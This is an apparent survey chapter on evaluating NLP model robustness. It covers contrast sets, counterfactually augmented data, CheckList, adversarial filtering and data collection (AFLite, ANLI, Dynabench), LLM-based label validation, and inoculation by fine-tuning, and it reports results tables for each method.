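### Results on ten datasets

Gardner and colleagues took a model at or near the state of the art for each dataset and trained it on the original training data only. These are the results for eight of the ten, in percent (F1 for Quoref and DROP):

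| Dataset | Task | Original test | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSPECTRUM | Does an argument support a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| IMDb | Is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MATRES | Which of two events came first? | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| DROP | Questions that need counting or arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
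| NLVR2 | Is a sentence about two photographs true? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| Quoref | Questions that need pronouns resolved | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| UD English | What does a prepositional phrase attach to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The groups differ in size, so the consistency column does not rank the tasks. BoolQ groups have almost six items on average, and IMDb groups have two.

Researchers checked whether the edits had made the items harder by answering at least 100 original items and their edited versions from each of four datasets. None of them answered items they had edited themselves. Their accuracy hardly changed on IMDb (94.3% on the original items and 93.9% on the edited ones). On Quoref it fell from 95.2% to 88.4%, so greater difficulty may explain nearly half of the model's 15-point drop on that dataset.

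The lowest consistency in the table is for a parser that must decide which word a prepositional phrase modifies. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase "with local US commanders" modifies "talks". In the edited version, "They demanded talks with great urgency", "with great urgency" modifies "demanded". The parser got both sentences right in 17.3% of such pairs, while choosing at random would give 25%. Gardner and colleagues infer that the parser consistently chooses the same attachment after "demanded talks with", whatever follows. An ordinary test set would be unlikely to show this, because those three words rarely occur in it twice. The same type of parser scores 95.7% on a standard benchmark.

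If the builders record what each edit changed, the set also shows where a model is weak. On DROP, the model scored 67.5 F1 when an edit added a reasoning step but 47.3 when it reversed the order of events.

*Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with Flan-T5, an 11-billion-parameter model already trained on the original datasets. The model's ordinary scores were better than those from 2020 on almost every task. Consistency had risen a lot on IMDb and Quoref but not on BoolQ or DROP, and it was high only on IMDb. Asking the model to reason step by step did not raise consistency on any dataset.

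### Who should write the edits, and when

Researchers who knew the datasets well, in most cases the people who had created them, made the edits. Most edits took one to three minutes, so 1,000 would take 17 to 50 hours, which Gardner and colleagues describe as about a person-week. Three people made and checked 947 DROP items in about 16 hours, but a single parsing item took 10 to 15 minutes because few sentences allow the required change.

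Gardner and colleagues used experts because a dataset's creators know which abilities it is meant to test, and this is hard to explain to crowd workers. The IMDb results support this choice. Kaushik and colleagues had crowd workers edit the same test reviews, and a BERT model with 93.2% accuracy on the originals scored 88.3% on the edited ones. A BERT model with similar accuracy on the originals scored 84.2% on the experts' versions. Gardner and colleagues also advise against generating label-changing edits automatically, because a program that can reliably detect when the label has changed must already be able to do the task.

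They also kept models out of the process. An editor who sees a model's answers while working will gradually target that model's particular mistakes, which makes the set less informative about other models. They allow editors to consult a model on a few trial edits to find out which phenomena deserve attention. Using a model to filter out easy items, as some datasets do, introduces the same bias.

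A model can distort a test set even if it only checks the finished items. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) studied pairs of one acceptable and one unacceptable sentence in English and Quebec French. A language model passes a pair if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. Tang and Qu asked Gemini 3.8 Flash to rate each sentence and flagged every pair in which the sentence labelled acceptable did not get the higher rating. Many of the flagged pairs had labels that most human judges supported, and ten small open models scored 18.9 points lower on these than on the human-supported pairs that Gemini had accepted. Removing all flagged pairs raised the models' scores by 5.6 points, while removing the same number at random made no difference.

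Some of those pairs are probably just difficult, since the models also scored 13.7 points lower on pairs where a single human judge disagreed with the label. But the pairs identified by Gemini's ratings were even harder. The ranking of the ten models barely changed, so the distortion was mainly in the absolute scores.

Gardner and colleagues recommend publishing a contrast set together with its dataset. If it comes years later, researchers will already have drawn conclusions from inflated scores, and the people editing the test items will know how existing models fail. Publishing early also requires the dataset's creators to state in advance what would convince them that a model has the intended ability. Gardner and colleagues published all ten of their own sets after the original datasets, but they consider this better than having none.

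### Why passing proves less than failing

Gardner and colleagues write that contrast sets have "solely negative predictive power". A model that fails a correctly labelled group does not follow the true boundary around that item, but a model that passes may still fail on nearby inputs that the group leaves out. A model that is right on every input near an item must pass that item's group, so measured consistency, the share of groups passed, is an upper bound on how often the model follows the true boundary.

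They try to keep this bound tight by starting from real test items and by not providing similar edits as training data, because the edits have their own patterns, which a model could learn. The limitation also applies to HANS, the stress tests and ordinary test sets, which all contain only a sample of possible inputs.

Some ways of using a contrast set make passing even less informative. *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024), a set of benchmarks based on the European Union's AI Act, includes edited BoolQ questions. The prompt contains the original question with its correct answer, followed by the edited question, whose correct answer is always the opposite. A model could therefore score 100% by reversing the answer given in the prompt. The suite also reports accuracy rather than consistency.

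### The same edits as training data

If edited items expose a shortcut, training a model on such items might remove it. Kaushik and colleagues called these training items counterfactually augmented data. They paid crowd workers $0.65 per edit to make positive film reviews negative and negative ones positive, while keeping the text coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. For SNLI, workers rewrote the hypothesis to fit each of the other two labels, and separately did the same with the premise, which gave four new pairs for every original.

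A simple word-based classifier trained on the unedited reviews learned that "horror" indicates a negative review and "romantic" a positive one. Workers had no reason to change these words, so in the combined data each word appeared about equally often with both labels and no longer predicted the label. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of BERT models trained on equal amounts of data.

| Training data | Original test items | Edited test items |
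|---|---|---|
| IMDb, 3,400 original reviews | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| IMDb, 1,700 originals and their edits | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| SNLI, 8,300 original pairs | 77.8 | 55.4 |
| SNLI, 1,700 originals and their edits (8,300 in all) | 73.5 | 67.1 |

Accuracy on the original items fell by 1.7 points on IMDb and 4.3 on SNLI, an early instance of the trade-off with ordinary accuracy. The gains on edited items are weak evidence of better generalisation, because the same kind of worker wrote the training and test edits under the same instructions. Text from other sources is a better test, and the model trained with edits also did better there, by 5.1 points on Amazon reviews, 3.6 on Twitter posts and 4.1 on Yelp reviews.

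For NLI, the out-of-distribution results were worse. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on the same edited SNLI data and tested it on MNLI. The model did no better than when it was trained on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. On the negation stress test, it did worse than when it was trained on those ordinary pairs or on the 1,700 originals alone. Adding the edits to the originals helped on MNLI, but adding any other 6,600 pairs would also have helped. The edited data was also less varied, with about 30% fewer distinct word sequences than ordinary data of the same size. Since an edit takes workers about as long as a new item, Huang and colleagues saw no clear reason to pay for edits as training data.

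Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer an explanation based on a linear model. In a simplified version, each item has two numerical features that are real evidence for the label, r₁ and r₂, and a third, s, that is a shortcut. In the original data, all three tend to be positive when the label is +1 and negative when it is −1. To reverse the label, an editor changes only the sign of r₁. When the original and edited items are combined, s and r₂ are each positive equally often with both labels, so the best linear model gives both a weight of zero. This is the intended result for s, but it also makes the model ignore the real evidence in r₂. If r₁ carries only a small part of the real evidence, the model does worse on data where the shortcut fails than a model trained only on the original items.

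Real edits produced a similar result. RoBERTa trained on items that workers had edited by inserting words scored 79.3% on other insertions but 55.0% on edits involving negation. Training on the same amount of ordinary SNLI data gave 69.3% on the negation edits. The workers' edits also introduced artifacts. Negation words appeared with the contradiction label even more often in the edited data than in the originals, which probably explains the poor results on the negation stress test. Accuracy on MNLI rose when Joshi and He included more kinds of edit while keeping the amount of data fixed.

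The evidence remains more favourable for sentiment. In *CREST* (2023), human-written edits improved an IMDb model on every out-of-distribution test set, and a few machine-written ones helped even more. One plausible reason is that a film review expresses its opinion in many places. A worker has to change most of those places to reverse the opinion, but can often reverse an NLI label by changing one word.

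### CheckList: simple tests for each ability

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, borrowed from the way engineers test software. Their method, CheckList, starts with a table that has a row for each ability a model should have, such as handling negation, names or the order of events. The columns are three types of test, and the user tries to fill in each cell. These are examples for sentiment analysis, with the failure rates of Google's commercial system in November 2019:

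| Type of test | What it requires | Example | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | The right label on simple items | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." is positive or neutral | 90.4% |
| Invariance | The same prediction after an irrelevant change | Replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline | 20.8% |
| Directional expectation | A change in the expected direction, or none | Adding "You are lame." must not make a tweet more positive | 34.6% |

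Minimum functionality tests need labels, which usually come from templates, as in HANS. The other two types only compare a model's predictions before and after a change, so they work on unlabelled text. Ribeiro and colleagues ignored changes of 0.1 or less in predicted probability.

Unlike most challenge sets, the tests are meant to be easy. BERT correctly classified 91.5% of the items containing negation in an ordinary sentiment test set, but it failed 84.8% of the items like the one about the plane. It also failed 94.6% of the tests with neutral sentences, which is less surprising because its training data had no neutral label.

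Ribeiro and colleagues then gave 18 people two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. Those without CheckList found an average of 2.2 bugs they considered worth fixing, those given its list of abilities found 5.5, and those also given its templates found 6.2. Gupta and colleagues ran CheckList's tests for duplicate questions on 19 models with up to 13 billion parameters. Every model scored above 89% on the ordinary test set, but none exceeded 95% on even half of the CheckList tests. Larger models generally did better, up to a point.

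### Changing the label or keeping it

An edit that should change the label detects a model that is not sensitive enough, and an edit that should keep it detects one that is too sensitive. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) uses the terms "obstinacy" and "fickleness" for these faults. Two extreme models show why a test suite needs both kinds of edit. Suppose that there are only two labels and that both models answer the original item correctly:

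| Model | Edit that keeps the label | Edit that changes the label |
|---|---|---|
| Never changes its answer | passes | fails |
| Changes its answer after every edit | fails | passes |

A classifier that reads only the hypothesis passes every invariance test that alters only the premise. An invariance test also can't detect a model that gives the same wrong answer twice. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large benchmark suite, therefore combines invariance tests with the contrast sets for BoolQ and IMDb.

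Edits that keep the label are much more common because programs can make them in bulk. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran about 560,000 automatic tests on GPT-4 and two open models, most of them based on edits that should not affect the answer. The models violated the expected relation in 18% of cases on average. The researchers examined 937 violations by hand and found that only about 60% were real faults. Most of the others occurred because the automatic rewrite had changed the meaning.

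## What happens when a model helps to choose the test items?

Researchers can also use a model's mistakes to choose test items. In adversarial filtering, an algorithm filters an existing dataset to remove items that are easy for a model. In human-and-model-in-the-loop collection, people write new items until the model gets one wrong. In both methods, the model used for selection is called the adversary. Researchers don't have to identify shortcuts in advance, but the adversary's particular weaknesses shape the test.

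### Removing the items that are easy to predict

The best-known filter is AFLite, which first appeared in *WinoGrande* (2019), a large collection of pronoun problems modelled on the Winograd Schema Challenge. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied it to SNLI and other datasets. It has six steps:

1. Fine-tune the adversary model on a small part of the dataset (10% for SNLI) and discard that part.
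2. Use the adversary to turn each remaining item into a list of numbers, its embedding.
3. Split the remaining items at random. Train a linear classifier, a very simple model, to predict labels from the embeddings in one part, and let it label the other part. Repeat this with many random splits.
4. Give each item i a predictability score, p(i) = (correct predictions for i) / (all predictions for i), counting only classifiers that did not train on i.
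5. Remove the items with the highest scores, up to k of them, as long as their scores reach a threshold τ.
6. Go back to step 3 with what is left. Stop when fewer than k items reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to a chosen size.

An item's score is the fraction of classifiers that label it correctly without having trained on it, so an item that 36 of 40 classifiers get right scores 0.9. The assumption is that an artifact probably reveals the label if even a linear classifier can predict it from the embedding.

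With RoBERTa as the adversary, AFLite cut SNLI's training set from 550,000 items to 92,000. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6%, and the accuracy of a version given only the hypothesis fell from 72.0% to 48.5%. The smaller training set explains little of this, since RoBERTa still scored 88.3% after training on 92,000 random items. Filtering with ESIM, a much weaker adversary, lowered RoBERTa's accuracy to 78.9%.

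Some of the removed items did contain shortcuts. RoBERTa trained on a milder filtered version of SNLI, with 182,000 items, scored 46.3% on the non-entailed subsequence items of HANS, compared with 19.6% when trained on a random sample of the same size and 28.2% when trained on the full dataset. But human accuracy also fell on the strictly filtered data, from 88.1% to 77.8%. Le Bras and colleagues estimated human accuracy from the five annotator labels on each item, and they acknowledge that the filter may remove items that are easy for legitimate reasons.

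### Filtering only the test set

Le Bras and colleagues filtered the training and test items together. Phang and colleagues changed the algorithm to isolate the effect of filtering on the test. They ran AFLite on the training items. In each round, they used the same linear classifiers, trained only on training items, to label the evaluation items, and removed the evaluation items that reached the threshold.

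They did this with 18 adversaries on four datasets: MNLI, SNLI and two sets of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations (Cosmos QA and SocialIQA). Then they fine-tuned the same 18 pretrained models on unfiltered training data and tested each one on every filtered set.

Stronger adversaries produced harder tests. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI evaluation set. On the items left after filtering with the strongest adversary, a large version of a newer model called DeBERTa, none scored above 45%. Scores fell less on the multiple-choice datasets, where most models stayed far above chance.

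The ranking of the models changed with the choice of adversary. With strong adversaries, all the scores on MNLI and SNLI fell between about 35% and 45% (guessing gives 33%), so a few items could move a model several places. Phang and colleagues point out that some of this is unavoidable, because removing everything the models can solve leaves mostly noise. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA the stronger models still tended to rank higher, though the exact order varied.

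When the adversary and the tested model came from the same pretrained model, the tested model's rank never improved and usually dropped by several places. Only the weakest models kept their rank, because they were already at the bottom. Random noise is unlikely to explain this pattern, since it would move models up as often as down.

The filter also tended to keep items with disputed labels. Five annotators had labelled each evaluation item in MNLI and SNLI, and an item needed at least three matching labels to enter the dataset. The stronger the adversary, the less the annotators agreed on the items that remained. They agreed strongly on the items that the filter removed in its first round, whichever adversary it used.

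One likely reason is that the filter tends to keep mislabelled items. A good classifier predicts the right answer, which doesn't match the label, so the item looks difficult. If 300 of 10,000 items have wrong labels and the filter keeps 1,500 items, including all 300, the share of wrong labels rises from 3% to 20%. A model that understood every item would then score 80%. Phang and colleagues could not tell how many of the disputed items were mislabelled and how many were ambiguous or difficult. For disputed items, they suggest collecting more labels and having models predict how human answers are distributed.

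### Writing items against a live model

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) had crowd workers try to fool a model. Each worker got a short passage and a label, and had to write a hypothesis that fitted the label but that the model would misclassify. The worker saw the model's predicted probabilities after each attempt and could try up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones. When the model made a mistake, two other people checked the label, and a third broke ties.

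One passage defined melee weapons as those for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast with ranged weapons. A worker wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat" as a contradiction, and the model predicted "entailment". One checker agreed with the worker and one chose "neutral", so the third checker decided the label by choosing "contradiction".

After each round Nie and colleagues trained a stronger adversary on the new data and started again:

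| Round | Adversary and its training data | Passages | Verified error rate | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT: SNLI, MNLI | Wikipedia | 18.3% | 3.4 |
| 2 | RoBERTa: the same, FEVER and round 1 | Wikipedia | 8.1% | 6.4 |
| 3 | RoBERTa: the same and round 2 | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech and others | 8.6% | 6.4 |

The verified error rate is the share of all hypotheses that the model got wrong and whose labels the checkers confirmed. The resulting dataset, ANLI, has about 163,000 training items, including many that the model got right. Its 3,200 test items are all verified errors, so the adversary for round 1 scores 0% on that round's test. In rounds 2 and 3 the adversary was a group of RoBERTa models, and the program picked one at random for each attempt. A single RoBERTa model with the same training scored 19% and 20% on those rounds, well below the 33% expected from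 guessing.

Nie and colleagues then trained three models on SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and all of ANLI. XLNet is another pretrained model from 2019.

| Model | MNLI | Round 1 (against BERT) | Round 2 (against RoBERTa) | Round 3 (against RoBERTa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.0% | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% |
| XLNet | 89.6% | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% |
| RoBERTa | 91.0% | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |

RoBERTa scores 16 points higher than BERT on the items written to fool BERT, but less than one point higher on those written to fool RoBERTa (rounds 2 and 3). XLNet scores higher than RoBERTa in both of those rounds. Phang and colleagues found a similar penalty for the model used to filter test items.

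Adversarial writing removed the artifacts of earlier datasets but left new ones. A hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI and MNLI scored between 29% and 33% on ANLI, no better than guessing. When Nie and colleagues added FEVER and ANLI to its training data, it scored 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8% on the three rounds. In rounds 2 and 3, RoBERTa did only about two points better with the passage than without it. Nie and colleagues interpret this small gap as a sign of how hard the items are, since RoBERTa trained on ANLI alone reached 86% on MNLI and so must have learned something about the task. Still, most of RoBERTa's gain over guessing in those rounds could have come from the hypotheses alone.

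In a sample of 500 ANLI items per round, 53% to 63% depended on outside knowledge or additional facts. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, labelled all the development items by the types of inference involved, so that researchers can score models on each type separately.

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, turned the procedure into a public website with tasks in NLI, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. They treat the verified error rate as a measure of progress in itself, since better models should be harder to fool. In the data collected by 2021, the rate ranged from 33% for NLI to 44% for hate speech, but the tasks are hard to compare because their interfaces and adversaries differed.

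### Is a harder test a better one?

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue that collecting items that current models get wrong is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. They agree that ordinary benchmarks had become too easy. Difficult items are valuable because detecting an improvement from 98.0% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many test items as detecting one from 80% to 81%. But a benchmark should also cover the full range of language involved in the task, have reliable labels and discourage harmful social biases, and choosing items that a model gets wrong doesn't ensure any of these.

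Such a test can also give a high score to a model that differs from the adversary but is no better. Suppose the adversary gets 100 of 1,000 items wrong and the test keeps only those 100. A new model that makes the same 100 mistakes scores 0%. Another that makes 150 mistakes, all on other items, scores 100%, although it is less accurate overall. Bowman and Dahl suggest that a developer could exploit this by avoiding the data the adversary was pretrained on.

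Coverage also falls, for a similar reason. If the adversary handles negation well, few items with negation will remain in the test, and a new model that cannot handle negation will lose few points. Bowman and Dahl would rather improve ordinary test sets, for example by having experts add items that fill gaps, as in contrast sets, or by paying crowd workers extra to avoid overused words.

Kiela and colleagues, who published their paper in the same month, discuss many of the same objections as Bowman and Dahl but do not answer them by name. They argue that the worst case matters more than the average for systems in critical uses. They accept that adversarial writing may produce unnatural text, and recommend combining it with ordinary data. They propose using ensembles of models with different architectures to reduce dependence on one adversary. They would also evaluate each new model on all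 previous rounds and on good static test sets, so that old abilities are still tested. They concede that nothing guarantees a fair test of models that do not exist yet.

An adversarial ensemble probably needs to mix architectures. ANLI used an ensemble of RoBERTa models, and RoBERTa still lost its lead. Dynabench's fourth round of NLI data accordingly uses two models with different architectures. Phang and colleagues expect a mixed ensemble to reduce the penalty for any one model, but not the excess of disputed labels, because the excess appeared with every adversary. Evaluating on earlier rounds only partly restores coverage, since those test sets also consist of model errors, so ordinary test sets are still needed to cover the rest.

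The method is also expensive. Kiela and colleagues put the cost of an ANLI item at about $1.00, compared with $0.50 for a validated SNLI item and $0.64 for an MNLI item. They hope adversarial test sets will stay useful for longer.

### Adversarial questions as training data

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, ran an experiment to test whether adversarial items make better training data. They randomly assigned crowd workers to write questions that BERT would get wrong, questions that ELECTRA would get wrong, or questions with no model involved. All the workers used the same pool of Wikipedia passages and received the same base pay of $0.75 per five questions. The adversarial groups earned $0.15 more for each question that the model got wrong.

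The researchers made two training sets from the BERT group's questions, one with only the successful questions and the other with a random selection. A third set came from the workers without a model. Each set had about 11,300 questions, with the same number from each passage. The table gives the percentage of RoBERTa's answers that matched exactly after training on each set.

| Training questions | Adversarial test against RoBERTa | SQuAD | BioASQ (biomedical) | DROP |
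|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, successful only | 21.9 | 60.0 | 35.6 | 34.1 |
| Adversarial, random selection | 21.3 | 65.4 | 40.4 | 38.1 |
| Written without a model | 12.8 | 66.4 | 41.3 | 24.4 |

Training on adversarial questions improved results on adversarial tests but usually worsened them on other tests. BERT did significantly better on nine of twelve datasets from other sources when trained on ordinary questions instead of adversarial ones. DROP was an exception, but it is consistent with this pattern because its creators also collected it adversarially. Adding the original 23,100 training questions narrowed the differences.

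The random selection did better than the successful questions on most tests, so choosing only questions that the model got wrong did not improve training. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that how people write when they face a model matters more than whether they succeed. Those workers wrote fewer questions of the kinds that BERT answered well, which is the loss of coverage that Bowman and Dahl describe. In one sample of 1,130 ordinary questions, 148 began with "when", compared with 50 of the same number of successful adversarial questions.

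More rounds of data collection may fix this problem. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), Wallace, Williams and colleagues collected NLI hypotheses for ten passages over 20 rounds. One group of workers wrote against a model that was retrained after every round, another against a fixed model, and a third without a model. Experts then wrote roughly 1,000 test items for the same passages, also without a model.

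For the first four rounds, the ordinary training data gave the best results on the expert test. After 20 rounds, the model trained on data from the group with the retrained adversary made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. Its training items were also more varied and had fewer artifacts. As the adversary learned to handle one kind of item, workers had to find another. Wallace and colleagues used only ten passages so that the model could improve quickly, and the test used the same passages. It is therefore uncertain how many rounds a full-size dataset would need.

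### When a model checks the labels

Using a model to validate labels makes a test easier, because the model may treat items it gets wrong as mislabelled and discard them. An adversarial filter has the opposite effect because it keeps the items that a model gets wrong. Tang and Qu's November 2026 study of acceptable and unacceptable sentence pairs measures how much easier validation makes a test.

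Tang and Qu used 348 English sentence pairs from BLiMP, with 19 to 21 judges each, and 1,693 pairs from its Quebec French counterpart, QFrBLiMP, with 12 judges each. The individual human judgments are published for both sets. They counted a label as supported if more than half of the judges chose the intended sentence, which left 19 English and 112 French labels unsupported. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna then validated every pair, once by choosing the better sentence and once by rating each sentence separately from 1 to 5.

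A high agreement rate is misleading, as the English results show. When choosing between sentences, the three models agreed with the human majority on 94% to 95% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five judges did. But they caught only 9% to 20% of the unsupported labels, whereas a single judge caught 47%. Most labels are right, so a validator that nearly always accepts the intended label will look accurate. The detection rates are rough because there were only 19 unsupported labels.

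Language models scored 18.9 points lower (95% confidence interval 15.8 to 22.1) on the supported pairs that Gemini's ratings flagged than on those that Gemini accepted. All ten tested models scored lower on flagged pairs, whichever validator was used. In one French pair about a painter's materials, 11 of 12 judges preferred "matériaux" to "médiums". All the validators flagged the pair, and only two of the ten language models got it right. Tang and Qu suggest that validators and tested models share such preferences because they learn from similar text, but their data cannot confirm this.

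Of the 426 French pairs that Gemini's filter removed, 341 had supported labels. Some of the resulting rise in scores is legitimate, since language models also do badly on pairs with wrong labels. Gemini's filter raised French scores by 3.4 points more than removing the pairs that humans rejected, but English scores were the same with either method.

A replication on 756 Dutch pairs, with the procedure fixed beforehand, found a smaller gap of 13.4 points. Filtering with Gemini raised scores by 1.6 points more than removing pairs at random did, but again by no more than human filtering. There is therefore strong evidence that validators flag valid pairs that are hard for language models, but only in the French data did model filtering inflate scores more than human checking would.

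### When a model in the loop is defensible

The case for using an adversary model to help choose items is strongest in training, provided that the new items supplement ordinary data and collection continues for many rounds. For comparing systems, Bowman and Dahl support competitions in which people try to make each system fail. These measure how difficult each system is to defeat, and the test does not depend on a single adversary model.

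A fixed adversarial test set can still show that models fail on valid items, if people have checked the labels. But it is a poor basis for ranking models, especially when some of them share the adversary's pretraining. Phang and colleagues advise against using the adversary's own score to measure difficulty. An LLM validator can save work by flagging suspicious labels, but Tang and Qu recommend sending these to human judges instead of deleting them.

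Anyone who publishes such a test set should disclose:

- the adversary or validator, with its version and training data, so that readers can recognise related models;
- the filter's settings or the number of attempts allowed, and how many items were rejected;
- human accuracy and agreement before and after selection, preferably with the individual labels;
- model scores on the unselected items as well, where these exist;
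- for an LLM validator, the share of human-rejected labels that it catches, and how many valid items it flags.

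## What does a low score prove, and what must be reported with it?

A low challenge-set score shows that one trained model got certain items wrong, but not why. In 2019, BERT scored 0% on the subject-object swaps in HANS. At least four explanations can fit a result like that:

- **A shortcut.** The model follows a rule, such as answering "entailment" whenever the words overlap.
- **A gap in the training data.** The data has too few items from which the model could learn the right answer.
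- **A limit of the model.** It could not learn the right answer even from suitable data.
- **A flaw in the test.** The labels are wrong, for instance, or the items do not require the ability they are meant to test.

A low score can reflect both a shortcut and a gap in the data or a limit of the model. The shortcut is what the model does, and the gap or limit may explain why. The pattern of errors on HANS is good evidence of a shortcut, but it does not show whether the data or the model caused it. For swaps, the retraining experiments pointed mainly to the data for BERT and to the model for Decomposable Attention, which ignores word order.

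Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, argue that a test is fair only if the training data is enough to support the generalisation the test requires. They built artificial NLI datasets that provably meet this condition, and standard neural models still failed. Only models designed for the task, which combine the premise and hypothesis step by step, did well, and even they made mistakes. Failure on such a test suggests a problem with the model rather than its training data. No one has proved that MNLI meets this condition for HANS, so researchers need another way to tell whether the model or its training data explains a low HANS score.

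### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed giving the model a small dose of the challenge data:

1. Train the model on the original data and measure its accuracy on the ordinary and challenge test sets.
2. Continue training on a few challenge items that are not in the challenge test set. Stop when accuracy on the original development set has not improved for five passes.
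3. Measure accuracy on both test sets again.

They used up to 1,000 challenge items and distinguished three outcomes:

| After inoculation | What Liu and colleagues infer | Where it happened |
|---|---|---|
| The challenge score rises to about the ordinary score, which stays high | The original training data lacked variety | Word overlap and negation stress tests |
| Neither score changes | The model has a weakness that some exposure does not fix | Spelling and length stress tests |
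| The ordinary score falls | The challenge data conflicts with the original data, for example in its labels or artifacts | Numerical stress test, Adversarial SQuAD |

On the word overlap and negation tests, training ESIM on only 100 items closed over 90% of the gap between its two scores. That is less than 0.03% of the size of the MNLI training set. The model may have learned to ignore the words that these tests add to every hypothesis. If so, its low negation score was not evidence that it cannot understand negation.

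On spelling errors, by contrast, neither ESIM nor the Decomposable Attention model improved much, and a version of ESIM that also takes individual letters as input did no better. The result on length is less informative, because ESIM scored only 2.5 points lower on that test than on the ordinary one before inoculation. A lack of improvement is also not conclusive. More data or a different training procedure might still work, and inoculation would also fail on a test full of random label errors, so people should check the labels first.

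The numerical test turned out to be flawed. ESIM closed the whole gap with 100 items, although nobody would expect a model to learn arithmetic from so few. Liu and colleagues found that three rules, applied in order, label 82% of the items correctly without any calculation:

| Rule | Items covered | Labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction" | 1,235 | 1,235 |
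| If the hypothesis contains one of these phrases, answer "neutral" | 2,664 | 2,532 |
| Otherwise, answer "entailment" | 3,697 | 2,466 |
| All three | 7,596 | 6,233 |

Rules like these do not hold in MNLI, which would explain why ESIM's ordinary accuracy fell substantially. Because of these rules, a high score on this test would not have shown that a model could reason about numbers.

The method needs challenge data with reasonably balanced labels. In the antonym stress test every label is "contradiction", so a model trained on it would learn to always give that answer, and its ordinary accuracy would fall sharply.

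### Learning the test instead of the task

Training BiDAF, a reading comprehension model, on 400 Adversarial SQuAD items closed more than 60% of the gap between its scores on the ordinary and adversarial tests, but its score on ordinary SQuAD fell by 7%. Liu and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to ignore the last sentence of each paragraph, as Jia and Liang's retrained model apparently had.

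Chen and Tanrikulu (2024), in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, tested this suspicion with a small ELECTRA model. They made another version of the challenge set by shuffling the sentences in each paragraph. They also tried a different way of choosing the inoculation items, taking the 500 on which the model's answers had varied most during training. The scores are F1:

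| Inoculation | SQuAD | Adversarial SQuAD | Adversarial SQuAD, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 71.0 | 69.1 |
| 700 random items | 84.2 | 81.3 | 73.9 |
| 500 selected items | 83.6 | 83.4 | 76.0 |

With random items, the model gained 10.3 points on the original challenge set but only 4.9 on the shuffled one, so about half of the improvement seems to have depended on the position of the misleading sentence. The selected items raised both scores further, but the difference between the two scores stayed at 7.4 points, compared with 2.0 before inoculation. Chen and Tanrikulu nevertheless conclude that their selected items reduce the dependence on position.

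A challenge set can itself have regularities that nobody has noticed. Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) therefore varied the training and test items separately in *Diversify Your Datasets*. For numerical reasoning, they generated pairs such as "There are 3 apples on the table" and "There are more than 2 apples on the table", and used different ranges of numbers for training and testing. BERT failed to generalise from one range to another. Ordinary inoculation could have missed this failure because it uses the same ranges for both. They also studied pairs like "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him", where the model could handle complex sentences only after training on a fairly wide variety of them. Successful inoculation thus shows that the model can learn this challenge set, but only a test with different sentences or numbers can show that it learned the underlying ability.

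### A later case of lost ordinary accuracy

Gupta, Bhat and colleagues (2021), in *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?*, applied inoculation to INFOTABS, an NLI dataset whose premises are tables of facts from Wikipedia. They edited hypotheses by changing names, numbers, dates and similar expressions, sometimes so that the label changed and sometimes so that it stayed the same. They then continued training a large RoBERTa model on 100 edited items. These are its accuracies in percent:

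| Test items | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 74.9 | 67.4 |
| Edited hypotheses, label changed | 51.5 | 57.9 |
| Edited hypotheses, label unchanged | 69.6 | 65.7 |
| The same hypotheses before editing | 68.9 | 68.1 |

Using 200 or 300 items made almost no further difference. Gupta and colleagues conjecture that the model had been relying on artifacts in the original data that do not work on the edited items.

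The last row suggests another cause. Accuracy hardly changed on the original versions of the edited hypotheses, all of which were entailed or contradictory. Most of the loss on the ordinary test set therefore probably came from neutral items, none of which the researchers had edited. A model inoculated without neutral items may learn to predict "neutral" less often. This would be a milder form of the label problem in the antonym test.

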